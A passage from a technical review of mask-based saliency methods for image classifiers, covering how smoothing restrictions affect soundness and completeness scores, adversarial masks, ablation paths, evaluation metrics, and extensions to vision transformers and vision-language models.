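The proof uses the fact that, after shuffling, the contributions in a run are a random sample of all the contributions. Since the full set favours the correct label, the chance that a sample of L contributions favours the wrong label shrinks roughly like exp(−c·γ²·L), where c is a constant. The first claim requires a single run to give the right answer, while the second requires every run to do so. Because there are at most d runs of a given length, the length required for the second claim grows only with the logarithm of d.

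A rough calculation assumes 50,176 inputs, a margin of 0.1, δ = 5%, and contributions that have a standard deviation of 1 when multiplied by d. Under a normal approximation, a given run of about 270 inputs then supports the correct label with 95% probability. Runs of about 2,250 inputs, or 4.5% of the total, are long enough that, with the same probability, none of them is misleading. But nearly half of the inputs still count against the correct label, and a free mask can select exactly those.

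The shuffle matters because evidence in photographs is clustered. If the six negative pixels in the small example were side by side, a run of four could total −8, and a perfectly smooth mask would support the wrong label. A random shuffle breaks up such clusters, but not reliably with only twelve pixels, and a given run of four still supports the wrong label 27% of the time.

But shuffling also removes the reason for preferring neighbouring pixels. The proof would work equally well for any list of about d large sets of pixels chosen before the shuffle, because it relies on the candidate masks being few and large. The theorem therefore supports restricting the mask family in general, but gives no special reason to make masks smooth. It also requires a minimum mask size, whereas most mask searches penalise area and so favour small masks.

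### The Imagenette experiment

For evidence on real photographs, Gupta and colleagues used 1,000 test images from Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their method is a preservation task that minimises

average of −log f_c(masked image) + λ_TV·TV(m) + λ₁·Σm

During the search, the replacement image is another photograph, drawn at random from the training set. Each of the 2,000 steps uses ten different photographs, so the mask has to make the network recognise the class against changing and often distracting backgrounds. Scoring uses grey as the replacement instead. By default, the mask is a 56 by 56 grid enlarged fourfold in each direction, with a total variation (TV) weight of 0.01. (One graph's caption gives the weight as 0.001, but the text and the results table use 0.01.)

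The table gives worst-case scores with ε₁ = 0.01 and ε₂ = 0.001.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, default | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Without upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| With TV weight cut to 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| With grey as the replacement | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Gradient multiplied by pixel value | 0.56 | 0.80 |
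| iGOS++ | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Bright spot at the centre of every image | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Removing upsampling raises completeness by only 0.02 but lowers soundness by 0.26. Weakening the total variation (TV) penalty has a similar effect. Since each comparison changes a single setting of one method, this is good evidence that both restrictions make wrong labels harder to justify.

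Judged by the older measures, less smoothing would have been the better choice. The insertion score was 0.74 for the default, 0.77 without upsampling and 0.80 with weaker TV regularisation. Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric was also better with less smoothing. Gupta and colleagues point out that only soundness gave a strong reason to use upsampling or TV regularisation.

The replacement image also mattered, mainly for completeness. Searching with grey instead of photographs reduced completeness from 0.84 to 0.64, even though the test used grey. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to random photographs making the task harder. Another possible reason is that a few pixels are enough to reach a high probability against plain grey. Ranking the remaining pixels well would then do little to raise the probability further, but the test depends on the full ranking.

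### Whether smoothing only weakens the search

Completeness and soundness both depend on G, so anything that makes all masks less convincing will lower completeness and raise soundness. A restriction could therefore improve the soundness score just by making the search worse at finding convincing masks. That doesn't seem to have happened on Imagenette, where completeness hardly changed, but Gupta and colleagues report larger drops in completeness on the full ImageNet with a ResNet-18 in their appendix.

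| Restriction | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Upsampling only | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| TV only | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

These scores cover only the two most probable labels for each image, because searching for a mask for each of 1,000 classes would take too long. They also use a more lenient soundness threshold, ε₂ = 0.1, so they are not comparable with the Imagenette scores. Even so, completeness falls by more than a quarter when both restrictions apply, which is hard to reconcile with Gupta and colleagues' general conclusion that the loss from smoothing is slight.

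The same figures suggest that smoothing weakens the search, but weakens false justifications much more than true ones. If the averages are a fair guide to individual images, the fall in completeness from 0.97 to 0.71 means that masks for labels to which the network assigns high probability lost about a quarter of their power. The rise in soundness from 0.19 to 0.75 means that masks for low-probability labels lost about three-quarters of theirs. These estimates are rough because they use averages of ratios, but the gap is large.

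The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. As the TV weight rises from 0 to 0.1, completeness falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and soundness rises from 0.28 to 0.75. On CIFAR-10, completeness falls from 0.92 to 0.77 and soundness rises from 0.17 to 0.57. These tests also covered only the top two labels.

The protection looks much weaker when the test includes all ten CIFAR-10 labels. Worst-case soundness is then 0.10 without TV, 0.11 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.19 at 0.1. Since ε₂ is 0.1 and G cannot exceed 1, the formula cannot produce a score below 0.10. Without TV, the search could therefore find a nearly perfect justification for at least one wrong label on almost every image. Even the score of 0.19 implies that the most easily justified wrong label reached an average probability of at least 0.53. (This version of the test kept between 20% and 60% of the pixels.)

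TV makes adversarial masks less common and less convincing, but a smooth mask can still be adversarial. In one published example, the network gives a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird a probability of at least 0.99 for "bird" and at most 0.00001 for "frog". A mask search with TV still produced a frog mask with an average probability of 0.71, compared with 0.90 for the bird mask. For a photograph of a ship, the mask for "cat" reached 0.18.

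The threshold ε₂ strongly affects how bad these failures appear, so a soundness score means little without it. The frog mask has a soundness of 0.14 when ε₂ is 0.1, and 0.0014 when ε₂ is 0.001.

Gupta and colleagues also did not test FGVis or ShearletX, the main alternatives to smoothing, which aim to prevent adversarial masks while keeping fine detail. Their results show that an unconstrained mask needs some restriction, but not that upsampling and total variation regularisation are the best restrictions.

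### High soundness without a good explanation

Fong and Vedaldi's method uses both a coarse grid and TV, yet it scores only 0.60 for soundness on Imagenette, barely better than Gupta and colleagues' method without upsampling and worse than a random map, which scores 0.69. Gupta and colleagues used a popular reimplementation that differs slightly from the original, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, using the two restrictions doesn't guarantee soundness. A method can also score well without them, since multiplying the gradient by the pixel values involves no smoothing and scores 0.80.

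A random map scores well on soundness because it rarely makes any label convincing, but its completeness is only 0.38. The bright central spot is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the network and still beats Fong and Vedaldi's method on both scores. Gupta and colleagues suspected that it benefited from photographers' habit of centring the subject, so they made a second test set by cropping a random corner from each photograph and enlarging it. On this set, the spot's completeness fell from 0.64 to 0.50 and its soundness from 0.71 to 0.54, while their own method scored 0.76 and 0.84. The Fong and Vedaldi reimplementation scored 0.48 for soundness, again below the random map.

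A method can also score well by returning the same mask for every label. Phang and colleagues' generator makes one mask per image and never produces a mask to justify an improbable label, so its soundness of 0.84 is easy to achieve. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though they note that it may be unintentional. When they reused their own top-label mask for every label, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. To detect this, they measure completeness for labels that the network did not choose but gave a probability of at least 0.01. Both methods that return a single mask score badly on this measure.

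The problem extends to methods that do accept a label as input. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared maps for a network's first and second choices on the same photograph. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map and tested whether the typical overlap was significantly below 50%. They examined five widely used methods related to class activation mapping on four convolutional networks and two datasets, and most failed. A method that ignores the requested label in this way can get a good soundness score for the same reason as Phang and colleagues' generator.

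Their own method takes a class's gradient and removes the part it shares with the average gradient of the classes the network most often confuses with it. For example, if the gradient for "tiger shark" were (3, 1) and the average for similar classes were (2, 0), only (0, 1) would remain. This should make the maps differ more between classes, but it doesn't necessarily make them sound. An unconstrained mask search would probably pass the overlap test easily, because it can build a separate adversarial pattern for each label.

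Jethani and colleagues share Gupta and colleagues' concern about masks that make a label look too likely, but recommend the opposite remedy. They argue that a map made for one label tends to hide the evidence for the others. They therefore propose one map per image, chosen so that the visible pixels keep the probabilities of all labels close to their original values. They prove that a map of this kind scores best on a test that reveals pixels in order of importance, provided that the method cannot use the true label and the test has an ideal predictor.

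On the desk photograph, such a map would be meant to keep "desk" near 0.67 and "desktop computer" near 0.13 at the same time. If it did so at every stage of Gupta and colleagues' test, it would score 1 for both completeness and soundness, even though it was the same for every label. Returning one mask for every label is therefore not cheating in itself, but a single mask cannot show which parts of the picture favour the desk and which favour the computer.

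### When a true explanation counts as unsound

Soundness checks whether a convincing mask reliably indicates that the network predicts the label, not whether the network used the marked pixels. In the twelve-pixel example, the six negative pixels do count against the predicted label, so a mask that marks them is accurate about the evidence. It misleads only if a reader takes it as proof that the classifier predicted the opposite label.

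This distinction matters for photographs with several objects. Gupta and colleagues show pictures of elephants and zebras together, for which a network may be confident about only one of the two. Their method produces separate, sensible masks for each animal, whereas Phang and colleagues' generator marks both animals whichever label is requested. Suppose the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.02 on the whole picture, and a mask that shows only the zebra raises the average probability to 0.8. The mask's soundness is 0.025, even though most people would call it a good explanation.

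The score is low because softmax makes the classes compete. Hiding the elephant raises the probability of "zebra" even though the zebra has not changed. Gupta and colleagues limit their definitions to images with one correct label and leave extending them to several labels as an open question. They also say the scores should serve as a "sanity check", not as proof that a method is safe to deploy.

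### Later uses of the two terms

Later work has mostly developed the general idea, without repeating the comparison between smooth and free masks. Soundness and completeness have also acquired other meanings. In *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), soundness is the share of a map's total importance that falls on features the network uses. Completeness is the share of the network's predictive information carried by the features the map marks as important. For example, if four pixels carry 4, 1, 0 and 0 units of information and a map gives them importances of 3, 0, 1 and 0, its soundness is 3/4 and its completeness is 4/5. Neither score involves a second label. For some gradient methods, completeness instead means that the importances add up to the class score.

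Li and colleagues' version relies on an assumption that adversarial masks break, although it seems at first closer to what people mean by a true explanation. Nobody knows in advance how much information each pixel carries, so they infer it from the network's accuracy on partly visible images. They assume that pixels that give higher accuracy contain more predictive information, but an adversarial mask can raise accuracy through the pattern it creates. Their scores therefore cannot show whether a free mask has found evidence or exploited the network.

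*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) builds the test into the classifier. Merlin selects part of the input to convince the classifier, Arthur, of the correct class. An adversary, Morgana, does the same for a wrong class, and Arthur may answer "Don't know!". Completeness is the probability that Arthur is right when Merlin selects, and soundness is the probability that Morgana fails to fool him. This standard is stricter than Gupta and colleagues' because the adversary can use a different strategy from the method that produces the explanations. But it applies to a specially designed classifier, so it doesn't directly show how to explain an existing one.

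*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the approach from pixels to higher-level concepts and acknowledges that nobody can search exhaustively for the best adversary when the input has many dimensions. The same limit applies to soundness scores for masks. A high score means one search failed to justify the wrong labels, though a better search might succeed.

Even with a perfect adversary, completeness and soundness can both be high when the features appear equally often in both classes. For example, ten cat photographs might each have a different small mark in the corner, while one of ten dog photographs has all ten marks. Each mark then appears once among the cats and once among the dogs, so knowing which mark is present doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs. If Arthur answers "cat" whenever he sees a mark, Merlin can convince him of the right answer for every cat, and Morgana can fool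 him on only one dog in ten.

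## How much smoothing to apply and how to judge the result

Gupta and colleagues' soundness results support some smoothing, but they don't identify a best amount. The search can still build adversarial patterns if there is too little smoothing, while too much makes small pieces of evidence disappear or moves the mask away from them. Choosing an amount also requires a way to judge masks, and the usual measures give conflicting rankings of fine and smooth ones.

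### From scattered points to a blob

A Gaussian blur spreads every mark in a mask over its surroundings and lowers its peak. For a square mark of width w on an otherwise empty mask, and a blur with standard deviation σ, the share of the original height left at the centre is

erf(w / (2√2·σ))²

where erf is the error function from statistics. The table applies this to marks of four sizes.

| Width of the mark | σ = 2 pixels | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 20 |
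|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel (an isolated point) | 4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 4 pixels (a small retinal lesion) | 47% | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 16 pixels (an eye) | 100% | 79% | 56% | 10% |
| 64 pixels (a head) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

A blur of 2 pixels removes isolated points and leaves everything larger visible. At 5 to 7 pixels the small lesion fades too, and the mask shows parts of objects. At 20 pixels, roughly the blur that Fong and colleagues applied before the pointing game, only the head stands out. The mark for the eye is about 48 pixels wide at half its peak value, so most of it lies on the area around the eye. These figures are for a finished mask blurred once. A search that blurs the mask as it runs can compensate by enlarging or grouping the marks.

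Strong smoothing can also put the mask in the wrong place. *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) describes a heavily smoothed mask for a photograph of a dog that shrank to a single patch in a corner. The patch still kept enough of the dog's head for the network to recognise the dog, but the mask's peak lay in front of the nose. The paper suggests that a corner is attractive because most of the mask's edge then falls outside the image, where it adds nothing to the total variation. A rough calculation supports this, since a disc of 5,000 pixels in the middle of an image has an edge about 250 pixels long, while a quarter-disc of the same area in a corner has about 125 pixels of edge inside the image.

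### Ablation paths

Sagemüller and Verdier replace the single mask with an ablation path, a sequence of masks that gradually swaps the photograph for a blurred copy. They write 1 for a removed pixel. With 1 for a kept pixel, a path is a set of masks m_t, for t from 0 to 1, that meets three conditions:

- m₀ keeps the whole image and m₁ keeps none of it;
- no pixel's mask value rises as t increases;
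- the average value of m_t is 1 − t, so the removed area grows at a constant rate.

The path's score is the average class probability along the way:

∫₀¹ P_c(image masked with m_t) dt

If the network gives the class a probability of 1 until 70% of the image has been removed, and 0 after that, the score is 0.7. Maximising the score is a preservation task over all areas at once. This takes about 50 steps, each running the classifier about 20 times. After each step, the method blurs the masks, may push their values towards 0 or 1, and restores the three conditions.

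Without smoothing, the search finds paths with nearly perfect scores, meaning the network keeps predicting the class until almost nothing of the photograph remains. Sagemüller and Verdier found that strong enough smoothing largely avoids these adversarial results, but that there is "no a-priori way of telling how smooth it needs to be".

They therefore varied the blur, using a ResNet-50 and 100 COCO images. They optimised two paths together, one that keeps the class for as long as possible and one that loses it as soon as possible, while keeping the two close to each other. The pixels where the paths still differ change the classification. With little blur, a separate group of paths had very high scores, and the researchers took these paths to be adversarial. The group disappeared at a blur of 5 pixels, and accuracy in the pointing game peaked at 7 pixels.

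From this they derive the practical rule of increasing the blur until the group of suspiciously high scores disappears. The rule needs no labelled objects, so it could also work on data very different from photographs. But it assumes that very high scores come from adversarial paths, though a path could also score well because the real evidence is compact.

With a different objective, which required a single path to preserve the class and its reverse to remove it, pointing accuracy fell steadily as the blur increased. On 100 VOC images, it was 73.8% with a blur of 2 pixels and 52.4% with 7, compared with 71.4% for always choosing the centre. The drift towards the border caused this decline. Suppressing the edges of the finished map raised accuracy with the 7-pixel blur to 76.4%, but it also hides objects at the edge.

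Settings that work on one set of images may fail on another. With an EfficientNet, a simple path found bees in 83% of ImageNet's bee photographs, outperforming the established methods. On larger, mixed collections, Sagemüller and Verdier could not find settings that kept the search stable. Their best version scored 49.3% on 1,000 COCO images, against 57.1% for Grad-CAM.

In 2024, Singh and Namboodiri, in *Saliency as a Schedule*, simplified the idea. They optimise one full-size map, which they smooth with a Gaussian and then sharpen, and treat it as the order in which to reveal the image. Subtracting a threshold t_k from the map and applying a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, gives a mask:

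m_k = sigmoid(map − t_k)

Twenty thresholds give twenty masks with evenly spaced areas, and each larger mask contains the smaller ones. The objective sums the class scores over all twenty masks, so it needs no area penalty. It still needs a smoothing width, which Singh and Namboodiri adopt specifically to avoid adversarial masks. They tested the method on small images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) with two convolutional networks.

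### Whether a second run gives the same mask

A mask is hard to trust if repeating the search produces a different one. Kang, Jung and Lee (2019) ran into this problem in *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models*, while looking for pixels that count against a class, meaning that blurring them raises the class's probability. For the class "abaya", a full-length garment worn by Muslim women, their final method picked out a moustache.

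Kang and colleagues started with a 28 by 28 mask enlarged to 224 by 224, with penalties on area and total variation. Even with both standard restrictions, running this search several times on the same photograph gave visibly different masks. Their evidence is an example picture, and they don't report how much the masks varied or explain what differed between the runs.

They suspect the softmax, because it makes a class's probability depend on the scores of the other classes too, so quite different masks can achieve the same result. They tried two remedies, one penalising changes in the average raw score of the other classes and the other penalising changes in the raw score of the target class. Each gave consistent masks in their examples, but the two remedies produced different masks. For "mobile home", the first marked the windows and the second marked parts of a truck. If the softmax explanation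 is right, more smoothing would not have helped much, because the objective had several good answers.

The best measurements of repeatability come from a method without a smoothness penalty. *What Pixels Are Enough?* introduces SEAMS, which searches for a full-resolution mask that preserves a network's output. At every step it randomly rotates, shifts, recolours and crops the masked image, sometimes leaving only a quarter of its area. This is much stronger jitter than Fong and Vedaldi used.

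The table compares masks for the class probability from five runs with different random seeds. Overlap is the area that two masks share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.

| Masks compared | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, different seeds | 0.617 | 0.841 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, different seeds | 0.601 | 0.836 |
| ViT-S/16 with ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.127 | 0.266 |

ViT-S/16 is a vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a convolutional network. For two masks of equal size, an overlap of 0.617 means they share about 76% of their pixels, and 0.127 means about 23%. *What Pixels Are Enough?* concludes that the two architectures rely on different evidence. That is plausible, but adversarial masks would also differ between networks and could still be repeatable, because each run on a given network would exploit the same weakness.

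A separate check compared masks for a trained network with masks for a copy with random parameters. The overlap was only 0.042, so the masks depend on what the network has learned. But the correlation was 0.278, about the same as between the two trained architectures. Some of that correlation probably comes from the photograph alone, so overlap is the more informative measure here.

### Deletion and insertion scores

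To compute the deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels in order of importance, plot the class probability as they go, and take the area under the curve. For the insertion score, they restore pixels in that order instead. In the invented example below, one map ranks the object's pixels first and the other ranks a scattered adversarial pattern first.

| Test and map | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
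|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, object first | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Deletion, scattered first | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Insertion, object first | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, scattered first | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

The percentages give the share of pixels removed or restored. Joining the points with straight lines gives the first area as

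0.25 × (0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0/2) ≈ 0.31

The scattered map scores better on deletion but worse on insertion. Deletion favours it because the test counts any fall in probability, whatever causes it. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and they blank the pixels because blurring small regions does too little damage.

Insertion has its own artefacts. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the test reveals an oval region on a plain background, the classifier may label it a balloon, so they start from a blurred image to reduce this effect. Adversarial masks can also score well on this kind of test. Sagemüller and Verdier's path score is also an area under a probability curve, and their unsmoothed paths nearly reached the maximum score.

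Some recent papers reverse the order of removal, so readers have to check whether a high or low score is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* removes the *least* important pixels first and treats a larger area under the curve as better. This is the insertion test run in reverse, since removing the least important 75% of pixels leaves the same picture as restoring the most important 25%, if both tests use the same replacement.

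The table gives two of its results for ViT-B/16, a larger transformer. The second test keeps the top 10% of pixels and fills in the rest by averaging neighbouring pixels, as ROAD does.

| Method | Area, least important removed first | Class probability with the top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| iGOS++ | 59.3% | 42.8% |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7% | 23.7% |

The least restricted masks do best, and the masks that are smooth by construction do worst. But the second test also depends on how many pixels a method clearly ranks, so a more concentrated explanation can score lower. On 100 images, SEAMS scored 79.6% after 50 search steps and 73.1% after 500. The longer search produced sparser masks, so more of the top 10% had to be filled with pixels whose mask values were nearly the same.

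Ordinary deletion counts a change to any other class, even if the change happens only because the edited image looks unnatural. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* proposes counting only changes towards a specific, plausible class. This should exclude many accidental changes, but not every adversarial mask, because Wagner and colleagues' unprotected search reached whichever class they chose.

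### Tests against object outlines

The pointing game and localisation error avoid this problem because they don't run the classifier on altered images, but they assume that the evidence lies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars partly by the road, where a map that correctly marks the road loses credit. Sagemüller and Verdier add that such misses may be the most informative cases.

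These tests favour smooth masks because blurring can move a mask's peak from an object's outline to its interior. Suppose a network recognises a cup by its rim and base, which appear as two thin lines 30 pixels apart. A fine mask peaks on one of the lines, perhaps a pixel outside the outline, and scores a miss. A blur with a standard deviation of 20 pixels merges the lines into a single peak halfway between them, on the plain side of the cup. This peak scores a hit, although the network used nothing there.

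Extremal perturbations therefore do well when judged against a person's outline and poorly when judged by class probability after keeping a fixed share of pixels. The disagreement extends beyond mask searches. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

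### Planted evidence

A test with a known answer would avoid both biases. The experimenter adds a mark of known size and position to some images and trains a network whose output depends on it. A mask succeeds if it covers the mark and little else. An adversarial pattern elsewhere counts as a miss even if it changes the network's score, and a smooth blob is marked down for any surroundings it includes.

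Several experiments already contain parts of this design. Danese and colleagues hid a small checkerboard in artificial scenes, the backdoor benchmark used known triggers, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Choosing a smoothing strength would require marks of different sizes. The blur calculation predicts that a mark 4 pixels wide would still be clear at σ = 2 and nearly gone at σ = 7, while a mark 64 pixels wide would be unaffected at either setting.

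The design requires checking that removing the mark changes the network's output, because otherwise the network may be using something else. It also requires checking that the network needs the whole mark, because otherwise a mask that covers only one corner of it could be correct. Even then, the best smoothing setting for a network trained on artificial marks may not suit a network trained on photographs, because the latter can respond to much finer and more varied patterns.

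### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. At that patch size, a 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches. This coarse grid restricts a mask only if the method masks whole patches. Each patch contains 768 colour values, and ViT-B/16 turns them into a token of 768 numbers, so fine patterns inside the patch can still reach the network.

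Many methods work with whole patches. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests its explanations by blanking the 196 patches one at a time, starting either from the most important or from the least important. Even on a grid this coarse, the order changed which method ranked higher on ImageNet. The paper's own method, BiCAM, had the better area under the curve when the least important patches went first (0.548 against 0.530 for AGCAM, a rival method, where higher is better). AGCAM was slightly better when the most important went first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better).

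*DD-CAM* (2026) looks for a minimal set of patch tokens that preserves the prediction, but it removes tokens just before the transformer's last block. It always keeps the CLS token, a summary token that by then already contains much of what earlier blocks gathered from all the patches. Finding a small set of sufficient tokens therefore doesn't show that the corresponding image patches would be sufficient on their own.

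Transformers may also need a different replacement image. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* found that plain black, white or average-coloured images seemed to be uninformative for ResNet-101, but a plain background often counted as evidence for a particular class in ViT-B/16. The mask search for the transformer therefore used a blurred copy of the image. The same behaviour could distort tests that blank out patches.

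SEAMS shows that a small part of an image can preserve a transformer's output when every pixel of the mask can vary freely. On ten images, masks covering an average of 1.7% of the area kept ViT-S/16's class probability at 0.934 with the rest of the image blurred. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, masks covering 1.2% kept it at 0.846. SEAMS's random crops and rotations make these masks more credible than masks from a search without such protection, but Wagner and colleagues' absent-class test would be a more direct check.

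### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in free text, so it has no single class score to optimise. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, construct one from the words that depend on the picture. They compute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with the original image and with a fully blurred one, and keep the tokens for which

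log P(token | image) − log P(token | blurred image)

exceeds a threshold. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of these tokens. In an answer naming Leonardo da Vinci as a painter, "was" and "by" stay likely without the image, and so do the later pieces of the name once the first has appeared.

Xing and colleagues then run a modified iGOS++ with bilateral total variation, weighted ten times as heavily as the area penalty. Khorram and colleagues had needed separate masks for deletion and preservation, but Xing and colleagues found that a single mask worked nearly as well for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and cut the time per image from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds. The choice of replacement image mattered more than the number of masks. On MMVP, a set of questions about easily confused pictures, the insertion score was 0.811 with blur, 0.696 with noise and 0.644 with a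 blank image.

Their method had better deletion and insertion scores than Grad-CAM and two methods designed for transformers, but it optimises almost the same quantities that these scores measure. They also had to discard more than half of the questions in each of the three main test sets, because at least one model's answer hardly depended on the image, so there was no important region for a mask search to find.

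The masks overlapped little with human attention maps, scoring 0.010 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.012 for LLaVA-OneVision, a related model that processes images at several resolutions. A small mask can score this low even if it lies entirely inside a much larger human map, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of disagreement. The rank correlations were also negative, at about −0.2, and mask size explains this less easily. The models may use parts of the picture that people ignore, or the search may have found regions that change the answer but didn't contribute to the original answer.
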